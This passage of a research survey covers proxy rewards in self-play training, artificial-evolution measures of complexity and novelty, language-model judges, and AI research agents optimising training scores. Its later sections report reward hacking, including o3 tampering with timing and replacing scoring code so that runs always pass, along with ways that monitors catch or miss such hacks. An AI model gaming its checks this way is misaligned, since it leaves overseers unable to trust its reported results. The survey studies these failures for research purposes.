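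The judge kept out "or" conclusions, but it had been instructed to give a score of zero to conclusions with several unrelated alternatives. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after a long test run, to penalise the flaws they saw in the statements produced. The experiment shows that a judge can suppress a flaw its designers already know about, but not that it would recognise a new one. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a judge that learns during training.

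They also report that the small model overtook a version with 671 billion parameters. The comparison is uneven, because the large model had four attempts at each target, while the small one had about 1,600 over 200 rounds and trained on its successes. Training without a proposer is the more relevant comparison. It left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million attempts. The full method solved almost 10% of those, though it made 8 million attempts.

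A reward for difficulty can also fail because of the solver. With one common training algorithm, the solver soon wrote nearly the same proof on every attempt at a given statement, so it either always or never solved it. The proposer then earned almost no reward, even though the solver still had many targets left to prove. The proposer stopped learning, and the full method did no better than training without one. The solver might have learned to prove some of the statements it never solved if its attempts had varied a little more.

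### Winning strategies that teach nothing

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, argue that these failures follow from the rules of the game between proposer and solver. A player that practises Go or chess against itself has to keep improving to win, but a proposer does not. If it finds a way to hold the solver's success rate at the level that earns the most reward, it can collect that reward indefinitely while the solver learns nothing.

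Their system uses one language model to plant bugs in real software and to repair them. The bug-planting reward is

reward = 1 − (1 + α)s if 0 < s < 1, and otherwise −α

with α = 0.8, and −1 for a bug that fails a set of validity checks. For valid bugs, this is the Absolute Zero formula multiplied by 1 + α and lowered by α, so the best success rate is the same whatever the value of α. Wei and colleagues put it at around 0.2, and the calculation above gives about 0.26 for eight attempts.

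The proposer's most direct strategy is to write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does. If the designer bans random tests, the proposer could write one that computes a scrambled number from the text of the solver's code and passes only certain values. Such a test always gives the same result for the same code, but the solver can't predict which code will pass. If the designer keeps the tests fixed, the proposer could put the random failure in the program instead, in code too obscure for the solver to find it. Wei and colleagues doubt that any rule could exclude every such trick as long as the proposer can write arbitrary programs.

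Wei and colleagues call another strategy tunnel vision, which works even if the proposer has much less freedom. The proposer finds one setting that controls difficulty and keeps adjusting it. Their example is long multiplication, where the proposer can always add digits. The proposer could also chain several problems together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver succeeds at each problem 80% of the time, it gets a whole chain of six right about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). To keep the success rate near that level, the proposer needs a chain of 13 when the solver reaches 90% on each problem, and a chain of about 133 at 99%. The solver gets better at this one kind of problem, but the proposer never has a reason to set any other kind.

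The "or" statements in Lean resemble tunnel vision, since the proposer could make them harder just by adding clauses. Wei and colleagues didn't observe the more elaborate tricks in their own system. They note that a proposer, however intelligent, may never find these tricks if it doesn't understand the game it is playing.

### When difficulty feedback hardly matters

Wei and colleagues used their system to train a 32-billion-parameter model on software projects, without giving it bug descriptions or existing test commands. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is well above that benchmark's typical measurement error of about 2 points. The model also stayed ahead of a comparison model trained on problems and tests prepared by people. Both benchmarks describe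 problems in ordinary language, which the model hadn't seen during this training, so the improvement carried over to a new kind of task.

But the difficulty reward contributed almost nothing. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the proposer only for producing valid bugs, regardless of how often the solver fixed them, the results were nearly as good. They suspect that the proposer can learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. This fits the average-reward formula, under which tasks with true success rates from 15% to 40% receive between 0.58 and 0.65 on Absolute Zero's scale with eight attempts, so the reward does little to steer the proposer toward any particular difficulty in that range.

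The instructions to the proposer made a clearer difference. When Wei and colleagues only asked for bugs, the proposer tended to make superficial one-line changes despite the difficulty reward, and the solver learned least. Asking it to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing in requests to undo past changes to the project worked best.

Results from the other systems also suggest that the solver can learn a good deal from a proposer with no difficulty reward:

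| System and benchmark | Before training | Only the solver trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters, coding and mathematics | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |

(The first row ends at 49.9 rather than 49.1 because Huang and colleagues report slightly different averages in different parts of their paper.) Training the proposer accounted for most of the gain in the first row, but only about a third in the second and a fifth in the third. The comparison understates the proposer's role in Absolute Zero because the proposer and solver share one set of weights, so the proposer changes as the solver learns, even when it earns no reward of its own.

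A reward that has little influence on the proposer is also unlikely to corrupt it much. This may be why Wei and colleagues saw real gains and no collapse after 150 training steps, while the proposer in Lean degenerated over a much longer run. Concluding from a short run that the reward is safe would be risky.

They recommend stopping well before the proposer has fully explored the rules, basing its tasks on large and varied collections of real material, and keeping it close to its original instructions. The proposer can still learn to write valid tasks and to judge difficulty roughly. This gives up on unlimited improvement, which was much of the appeal of self-play, but their argument suggests that a difficulty reward couldn't have delivered it anyway.

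### Rewarding the direction of learning

Two tasks can be equally hard but teach different things, and a solver's success rate can't be used to tell them apart. One way to do so is to train a copy of the solver on the proposed tasks and see whether it improves on a separate set of problems. SOAR, a method from Sundaram and colleagues, does this. It rewards measured learning progress directly but needs many extra training runs. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates each task's effect without those runs.

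The method uses the solver's gradient, the direction in which a small change to its weights would increase its error on an example the fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. If a practice task and a reference problem have similar gradients, a small training step on the task should also reduce the error on the reference problem. Writing g_task and g_ref for the two gradients, the proposer earns

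reward = (g_task · g_ref) / (‖g_task‖ ‖g_ref‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if the task and the reference problem push the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Without the division by the gradients' lengths, the proposer could earn more just by writing tasks with large gradients. In a single run with each version, the cosine beat the product without the division by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics. Difficulty is still used as a filter, since a task has to be one that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't.

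In the coding experiment, the reference was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. *CompassPlay* compares the new reward with the Absolute Zero formula over three runs of each, and with training only the solver in a single run:

| What trained the proposer | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (only the solver trained) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
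| Gradient direction | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The difficulty reward added about 2 points in coding and nothing in mathematics, which fits the results from the other systems. The gradient-direction reward's lead over the difficulty reward is fairly convincing in coding but less certain in mathematics, where its results varied by almost 3 points between runs. The reference problems were also in mathematics, so a gain there is partly what the reward was designed to produce. The gradients also take time to compute. When each method had about 69 hours of processor time, the lead was only 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

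The same experiment suggests why designers prefer an estimate to a direct measurement. A reconstruction of SOAR used 109 hours of processor time for 20 steps, against 95 hours for 200 steps with the gradient reward, and the model scored lower afterwards than it had before training. This was a single run that departed from the original method in five ways, so it is better evidence of how much processor time the method needs than of how well it can work.

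In Lean, the proposer found a way to exploit the new reward. *CompassPlay* used the same 3,323 targets as Bailey and colleagues, but no outside reference problems. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and earned reward for writing a new one whose proof had a similar gradient. The easiest way to match the gradient is to copy the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible statements were close copies of the theorem that the proposer had seen. Under the difficulty reward, the share of copies had fallen below 1% by round 40. In a separate check at one stage of training, 77.5% of the statements under the gradient reward were the original theorem with only the names changed.

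The proxy was correct in a narrow sense, since training on a copy pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the original. But the solver had already proved the original, so it had little left to learn from a copy.

The fix is to multiply the reward by 1 − J, where J measures how many words and symbols the new statement shares with the original. An exact copy has J = 1, so it gets no reward. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and J = 0.8 gets 0.19, while a more original statement with a cosine of 0.5 and J = 0.3 gets 0.35. With this change, close copies stayed below 0.5% of eligible statements from round 60 to round 150.

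The corrected reward took 93 rounds and 40% less processor time to match the number of targets solved in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward. But the final totals differed by only 21 targets (2,031 against 2,010), and each method was run only once. Over the period compared, rewarding novelty alone led to an average of about 8 fewer solved targets than rewarding difficulty, while the combined reward led to about 14 more. Even the version that mostly copied averaged about 3 more than the difficulty reward.

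## Complexity and novelty as targets in artificial evolution

Bailey and colleagues could check their proposer against a list of targets they had chosen in advance, but researchers who simulate evolution often have no such list. Their programs copy simulated creatures with random changes, keep some of the copies and repeat. Many researchers hope for open-ended evolution, in which new kinds of creature keep appearing for as long as the program runs. They want things nobody has thought of, so they look for general signs of success, mainly growing complexity and continuing novelty. Both are hard to measure even when no program is rewarded for increasing them.

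### What counts as complex

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. No program can compute K(x) for every string, so researchers usually substitute the size of a compressed file, which gives an upper limit on K(x). Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, object that random strings have the highest K(x). They want a measure that is low for both simple and random strings, and high only for interesting strings in between.

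Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which is the time that the shortest program for a string takes to print it. The usual definition uses the fastest program within a few bits of the shortest, so that the result doesn't depend on a single program. A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it.

Sophistication separates the structure in a string from the noise. Someone can describe x by naming a set S of strings and then saying which member of S is x. The first step takes K(S) bits and the second takes log₂|S| bits. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for which

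K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c

where c is a small allowance. Only the description of the set counts, so noise adds nothing. Effective complexity follows a similar idea, and *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) proves that strings with a high value also take a very long time to compute.

Take three strings of a million bits each: all zeros, the results of coin tosses, and the binary digits of π. Suppose the shortest program that prints the digits of π is 1,000 bits long.

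| Measure | All zeros | Coin tosses | Digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Tiny | About 1,000,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Highest of the three, but modest |
| Sophistication | Tiny | Tiny | At most about 1,000 bits |
| Compressed file size | Roughly 1,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |

The coin tosses have the highest Kolmogorov complexity because the shortest program has to contain the whole string. Their sophistication is tiny because S can be the set of all million-bit strings, which is easy to describe. The digits of π have the greatest logical depth of the three because a program has to calculate them, but fast methods exist. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) lists efficiently computable strings, along with random ones, among those that are not deep. None of the three strings has high sophistication. For π,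 S can contain only that string, so the sophistication can't be much more than the length of the program.

An ordinary compression program such as gzip looks for repeated stretches and common symbols. It finds nothing useful in the digits of π, so it stores them at full length, as it does the coin tosses. If evolution rewarded compressed file size, the easiest way to increase it would be to fill unused parts of the genome with random mutations. Logical depth also has a practical substitute, which *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) describes as the time needed to decompress a file. With gzip, this wouldn't distinguish π from the coin tosses either, because both files hold raw data and take about equally long to decompress.

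Calculating sophistication exactly, even if that were possible, wouldn't solve the problem. Aaronson and colleagues argue that the output of any short program using random numbers almost certainly has low sophistication. The set S can be all the outputs about as likely as x, and the program provides a short description of that set. A simulator of evolution is such a program, so its creatures could become as intricate as living things without their sophistication rising much above the length of the simulator. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that mathematicians can prove highly sophisticated strings exist but can't identify one, and that many complex objects count as simple because the definition allows unlimited computing time. Limiting the time would avoid the argument about short programs, but Aaronson and colleagues knew of no efficient way to estimate this time-limited version.

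The researchers settled for blurring the data before compressing it, and tested this on a simulation of cream mixing into coffee. They averaged neighbouring cells of a grid, sorted the averages into three shades and measured the size of the gzip file. As they had hoped, the file grew as the cream spread out and shrank once the two had mixed. But it also grew in a second simulation, in which the cream particles moved independently of one another, even though the researchers could prove that this system always stays simple. They traced the error to cells near the border between two shades, which tiny fluctuations switched from one shade to the other and back. They removed it by using more shades and correcting for border cells. The error arose without any optimisation, and the researchers had a proof to check the measure against. A population of creatures selected for this measure could score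 well by evolving patterns that flicker between shades, and its designers would usually have no such proof.

### Tests for open-ended evolution

One definition of open-ended evolution requires that a system always goes on to reach a more complex state. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) shows that this requirement is weak if complexity means Kolmogorov complexity. A trivial program that lists all strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) meets it, because it eventually reaches strings of any complexity.

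Mark Bedau and Norman Packard measured what selection preserves. In their evolutionary activity statistics, each component of a population, such as a gene, has a counter that increases for as long as the component survives. Researchers can compare the counts with those from a copy of the system in which selection is random, to see how much survival is due to luck. This method handles noise much better than file size does, because a useless random mutation gains no lasting advantage.

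The MODES toolbox (Dolson and colleagues, 2019) also filters out lineages that soon die out. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), the toolbox measures a system's potential for change, novelty, complexity and ecological variety. It should be hard for a system that only produces noise to score well on all four.

But the overview also notes that researchers can gather statistics only on the kinds of things they specified in advance. If simulated cells started to form bodies, a count of genes might miss the most important event in the run. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) argues more generally that an open-ended system will eventually behave in ways that no model of its current behaviour covers. Any measure based on such a model then stops applying, so designers can rely on their original measure less as the simulation becomes more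 successful.

In 2019 Arend Hintze described a very simple system that he claimed met all the proposed requirements for open-ended evolution. Taylor (2020) describes it in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a genome made up of the instructions left, right and forward. For every square it crosses, it earns points in inverse proportion to the number of other agents that crossed the same square. The compressed size of the genomes and the average difference between genomes from separate runs both grew exponentially, but the agents still did nothing except move around the grid.

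Selection in this system rewarded unusual paths rather than compressed size itself, but a long irregular path probably needs a long genome that compresses badly. A random sequence drawn from three possible instructions takes about 1.58 bits per instruction (log₂ 3), so its compressed size grows with its length even if the agent does nothing clever.

Hintze concluded that the field needed better definitions of complexity and diversity, and that with the right ones open-endedness might follow naturally. Taylor disagrees, saying that Hintze misread some of the requirements and that a complex result is a different goal from continuing innovation. Tierra, an earlier system of self-copying programs, produced complex and varied agents at first and then nothing significantly new. In Hintze's system, each instruction has a fixed meaning and the simulated world has no physics for the agents to exploit,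 so they can only find more paths of the same sort. Taylor's diagnosis is persuasive, but it comes from examining how the system works, and he doesn't offer a measure that would have revealed the problem.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) later defined a system as open-ended if an observer finds its products both new and learnable. This definition excludes white noise on a television screen. But whoever applies it has to choose the observer, and observers with different knowledge may disagree about the same system.

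### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley dropped the objective altogether. Their standard example is a maze with dead ends close to the exit. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains why ordinary evolution fails there. If robots score better the closer they get to the exit, evolution fills the dead ends with robots and discards those that set off in the opposite direction, which is the only way out.

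Novelty search gives a robot credit for behaving unlike the others. The designer describes each robot's behaviour with a short list of numbers b(x), and the score is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours seen so far:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(b(x), b(xᵢ))

*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) uses k = 15 in its mazes. Once many robots have ended up in a dead end, another robot that ends up there scores close to zero, so the search moves elsewhere.

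*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared several methods in mazes of increasing difficulty. In the most deceptive maze, selecting for closeness to the exit failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from the predicted trend, succeeded in 67. These results show that ignoring a goal can sometimes be the best way to reach it. However, the researchers built the mazes to mislead a search that follows distance, so novelty search should have less of an advantage on problems where getting closer to the goal helps.

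The success of novelty search also depends on b(x), the description of behaviour. In the maze, designers usually use the robot's last position, as *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) do. The goal is also a position, so a search that keeps reaching new positions will eventually find it. If the maze has 100 distinguishable places, there are only 100 behaviours to find. If the designer recorded the robot's position at ten moments instead of one, there could be up to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ behaviours, and the search could keep finding new routes for a very long time without leaving the first corridor. The choice of b(x) therefore brings back some of the knowledge of the goal that novelty search was supposed to do without.

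A poor description of behaviour can also admit behaviour that nobody had in mind. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Batra and colleagues used a method based on novelty search to find as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to walk. They described each gait by the share of time that each foot touched the ground, and assumed that a value of zero was impossible because a walker has to put its feet down. When they removed the rule that ended a trial after a fall, the robot immediately dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips, with both feet in the air almost all the time. The method had found a new value of the description, as it was designed to, but the result wasn't a way of walking, though it might still please a researcher who wanted surprising behaviour.

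### A language model as the judge of interest

Lehman and Stanley later co-wrote *OMNI* (Zhang et al., 2023), which cites their own novelty search as an example of a measure that agents can exploit. The paper quotes Goodhart's law, in Strathern's wording, to criticise hand-made formulas for interestingness in general. An agent can score well on novelty by producing many solutions that differ only superficially. An agent rewarded for learning progress could spend forever learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways.

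OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, since people often write about what interests or bores them and the model has read much of it. OMNI first measures absolute learning progress on each task, with an extended version of the method from the Minecraft study. It then puts the task on which the agent succeeds most often in an "interesting" group and asks the language model which remaining tasks are boring in comparison. It repeats this until it has sorted every task. Boring tasks keep only a thousandth of their usual chance of selection.

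The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues kept 15 tasks about gathering materials and making tools, which they counted as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeated the originals with a number attached, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks represented things far too hard for the agent and were set up so that it always failed. If all 105 learnable tasks showed equal progress, an agent guided by learning progress alone would spend 90/105, or 86%, of its practice on the boring ones. With OMNI's filter, the share would drop to 0.09/15.09, or 0.6%, if the language model sorted every task correctly.

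The second environment was BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions, and the third was AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned across ten runs. A task counts as learned once the agent's success rate reaches 20% in the first two environments or 60% in the kitchen.

| Environment | Tasks available | Uniform choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
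|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | Unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 against 46, although it hardly practised them. An agent that has learned to find iron presumably needs little extra practice to collect three pieces. This is good evidence that the filter improved learning in general and didn't just direct it toward the tasks its designers favoured.

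The result is weaker evidence that the language model understands what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues compared the model with a filter that used their own labels, and found almost no difference in results. But they had made the boring tasks by adding numbers to task descriptions, so in Crafter a one-line rule that rejected any task containing a number would have matched their labels perfectly. In another test, with pairs of tasks joined by "and", OMNI learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress and 101 for the hand-labelled filter.

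The kitchen had no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. Based on what the agent could and couldn't do, it suggested suitable next steps, such as picking up a knife. The other two methods drew on random tasks, most of which were far too hard. OMNI probably did better there in large part because its tasks were easier, regardless of how interesting they were.

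Synonyms caused the clearest failure. Zhang and colleagues added tasks such as "gather wood" alongside "collect wood". The language model classified these as boring, which would be right for a person, but this agent had no knowledge of English and had to learn each phrase separately. With OMNI, the agent learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone and well below the 389 it learned with the hand-labelled filter. After the researchers added a note to the prompt explaining what the agent lacked, the total rose to 393. The language model's criteria for interest were reasonable, but its assumptions about the agent were wrong. The researchers found this by comparing its judgements with labels they had written themselves.

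### Successors

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses a language model to write environments as computer code. The model can't take in the full archive of earlier tasks at once, so the system adds a second check, which finds the most similar tasks in the archive and checks whether the new one is interestingly different from them. Later papers that cite this work, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) and *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), also generate environments for agents to learn in.

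*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) returns to using formulas to measure interest but has a program search for them, whereas Herrmann and Schmidhuber derive their measure from a theory of compression. Each candidate is a short piece of code that scores a new mathematical concept or conjecture. An agent uses the score to decide what to explore, and the candidate survives if the exploration earns a high outside reward in the long run. This checks the measure of interest against an outside reward, though somebody still has to choose that reward.

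In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) checks such measures against people's choices. He uses Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written for Lean, and selects theorems that contributors marked as main results, that appear on curated lists, or that have a name. He then calculates how often a measure ranks one of these theorems above another from the same field that nobody singled out, where guessing would give 0.5.

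| What ranks the theorems | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| All features known once the proof exists | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single computable feature did as well as a weighted combination of features, which supports the complaint in *OMNI* about simple formulas. But that combination, with weights fitted to human choices, did slightly better than the language model. When the model was also given the proof, the two did equally well except on curated lists, where the model did better. Gangloff attributes this to the model having learned which results people teach and survey. That is useful for predicting what mathematicians already value, but probably less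 useful for recognising a new subject.

The theorems in this test came from people who weren't trying to score well on it. The fitted weights favour proofs that are long relative to the statement and draw on many fields. An agent rewarded according to these weights could pad its proofs with detours, and the high scores in the table would then mean little.

### Optimising against a learned judge

Zhang and colleagues wrote that any model, including the one in their own method, OMNI, would develop pathologies once something optimised against it, such as a task generator trained to produce tasks the model rates as interesting. OMNI's experiments don't test that case, because no part of the system was rewarded for producing such tasks. In Crafter and BabyAI the language model sorted a fixed list of tasks, and in the kitchen experiments it proposed the tasks itself.

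ACES, by Pourcel and colleagues, used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills that each puzzle required. The goal was an archive covering every combination of ten skills. Dharna and colleagues report that when the archive began with only three puzzles, the generator started to begin its code with comments that listed impressive skills, while the code itself did something simple and unrelated. The labeller copied the skills from the comments, so the archive filled up and looked varied. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller the code without the comments.

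In Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues evolved prompts meant to make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored how unsafe each answer was. Evolution produced prompts so unlike ordinary text that the scoring model failed too, classifying harmless answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. They switched to a judge that compares two answers instead of scoring one, which was more robust.

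A learned reward can also help an agent exploit a different measure. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent for the dungeon game NetHack with a reward based on a language model's judgements of progress. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. It passed the game's hand-written check for this 40% of the time by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. These made nearby monsters look like other characters at random, and the check counted it as success when one looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents had never found this trick. The researchers suspect that the language model's reward made their agent a better explorer, and so more likely to find a flaw in the check.

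A learned judge becomes a proxy too once something optimises against it. It still has an advantage over a formula because it can reject a boring task that its designers never listed. But people can often find a formula's weak points by reading it, whereas in ACES and Rainbow Teaming the researchers found the judge's weak points by looking at what the search had produced. The flaws that Bailey and colleagues told their theorem-proving judge to penalise were also found this way.

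Zhang and colleagues suggest retraining the judge on fresh human ratings as often as necessary. This should repair known faults, but people would have to keep reading samples of the output, and a faster generator would give them more to read. The raters would also have to be able to tell whether an unfamiliar task is worth learning. That is easy for a task like arranging silverware, but the raters may be guessing too in a field that nobody has explored yet.

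## AI research agents that optimise a training score

An agent that does AI research doesn't need a judge of what is interesting, because people who build language models already measure progress with numbers. The agent can change another model's training, or its own code, and keep the changes that improve the score. The score is usually a validation loss, a training speed or a benchmark score, and it is a proxy for how much the model has learned or how much the agent can do. The agent writes and runs programs, often on the same computer that calculates its score, so it may be able to change the measurement itself.

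### Where each score can rise without learning

Validation loss is a model's average prediction error on held-out data. It is the closest of the three to learning, since a model normally has to learn something about a kind of text to predict unseen examples of it. But if the held-out text leaks into training, the loss falls because the model has memorised it, as happened with Mittal and Gupta's panel of 24 questions.

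The loss also depends on its units. Language models read text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, and researchers often report the loss per token. Suppose a model's error averages 1 bit per character and its tokens average four characters, so its loss is 4 bits per token. An agent that can change how text is split into tokens could shorten them to an average of three characters, which would cut the loss to 3 bits per token without improving any prediction. Measuring the loss per character prevents this.

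Training speed is measured by how long a training script takes to run, or how long a model takes to reach a target loss. Faster training is useful because it lets the model learn from more data in the same time. An agent can shorten this time by writing better code. It can also cheat by skipping part of the training, tampering with the clock, or checking a fluctuating loss so often that one lucky reading meets the target early.

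A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of problems that a model or agent solves, and designers treat those problems as a sample of a much larger class. An agent can raise the score by finding the answers, editing the tests, or writing code that handles only the tested cases. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that an evaluation solved this way may no longer measure what its designers think it does. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions.

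All three scores can also rise by luck, without any cheating. As a simple example of overusing held-out data, suppose an agent tries 80 changes to a program that solves 30% of problems, and none of the changes has any effect. If the agent tests every version on the same 50 problems, and each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the top-scoring version will solve about 46% of them on average, but only 30% of new problems.

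### How often o3 gamed its score

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, behaved on two sets of tasks. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. Its RE-Bench tasks are open-ended problems in machine-learning research, in which the agent tries to get the highest score it can. HCAST is a broader set of software tasks, many of them graded pass or fail.

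The RE-Bench tasks that o3 gamed included writing a fast program for a graphics processor and building a system to solve programming-contest problems. In one run, o3 returned a correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that its program seemed almost infinitely fast. In another run, it replaced the scoring routine with one that always reported success.

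An early version of o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its HCAST runs, and METR saw similar results with the released version. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually gamed the scoring in every run.

METR suggests that the difference may arise because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. That would make the function easier to bypass and might also prompt the model to think of bypassing it. But this wasn't a controlled comparison. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and o3 worked on them with different supporting software. A clean test would give o3 the same tasks twice, first with the scoring code visible and then with it hidden.

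METR also looked for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it read every run in the three task families where a suspiciously high score had turned out to be a hack. On HCAST, it used a language model to flag suspect runs, then checked those by hand. When METR tried both filters on an older model's RE-Bench runs, the high-score filter found three cases and the language model found four, with two in common. If the filters miss cases independently, there were about six cases in all, and the language model catches about two thirds. The sample is tiny, but the language model would have to miss about 98% of the cheating on HCAST to explain the whole gap between 0.7% there and 30% on RE-Bench.

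Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the behaviour either. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-processor task followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. On a task about optimising a language model's training code, METR tested four additions to the instructions in 20 runs each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and most runs still began with a plan to game the score. When the instructions said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and o3 may have recognised this.

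People who did the same tasks were paid more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them.

o3 earned no reward for its scores in these tests. METR thinks it learned to cheat during training, in settings where cheating did earn reward, and carried the habit over. If so, the obvious remedy is to train the model with a penalty whenever a monitor catches it. METR warns that this would also favour any hack the monitor misses, and recommends repairing the scoring program instead. It is glad that the cheating it saw was so blatant, since o3 usually described what it was doing.

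*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching such hacks in programming tasks. A language model judge worked very well in clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only minimally. Held-out tests can show that a program fails on new inputs, but not how an agent arrived at a program that passes.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Schmidhuber, who proposed the reward for compression progress, also proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. In practice nobody can produce such proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark score.

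The system starts with one coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools for running commands and editing files. At each step the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive because later agents may build on them, an idea from research on open-ended evolution. The language model's weights never change, so any improvement must come from the tools and working methods around it.

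Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 steps on SWE-bench Verified, and separately on Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages. They then tested the best agent from each run on the other benchmark:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot | 24.5% | 30.7% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench, without access to Polyglot, solved nearly as much of Polyglot as the agent evolved on it. That is good evidence of real improvement. Evolving on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points, while evolving on SWE-bench raised it by 30. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs of general skill, but the second hardly supports that view.

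The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the improvements also carried over to other language models. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the evolved agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. The new code included a more precise editing tool and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and had a language model pick the best. Making several attempts takes more computation than making one, and the benchmark score doesn't account for this.

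The Polyglot run shows how much an agent's score can drop outside the tasks used to select it. The search tested its agents on at most 50 Polyglot problems, and the best agent scored 38.0% on those. It scored 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225 problems. The full benchmark includes the 50, so the gap between those problems and the rest is wider. The agent solved 69 problems in all, and if these include the 19 it solved during the search, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%.

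The starting agent solved about 14% of both groups by the same calculation. The evolved agent gained 24 points on the problems used for selection and about 14 on the rest, so roughly 60% of the apparent gain carried over to the other problems. With only 50 problems, a score can easily be off by 7 points in either direction. But selection favours agents that scored well by luck, so designers should expect some drop whenever they retest a winner.

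Zhang and colleagues also use coding scores as a second proxy. They assume that an agent with a higher score is better at improving itself, since changing its own code is a coding task. But an agent could be good at set problems and poor at thinking of useful features. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure that covers a whole branch of the agents' family tree. This measure is closer to the goal, but it is still based only on descendants that have already been tested.

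### A perfect score without a repair

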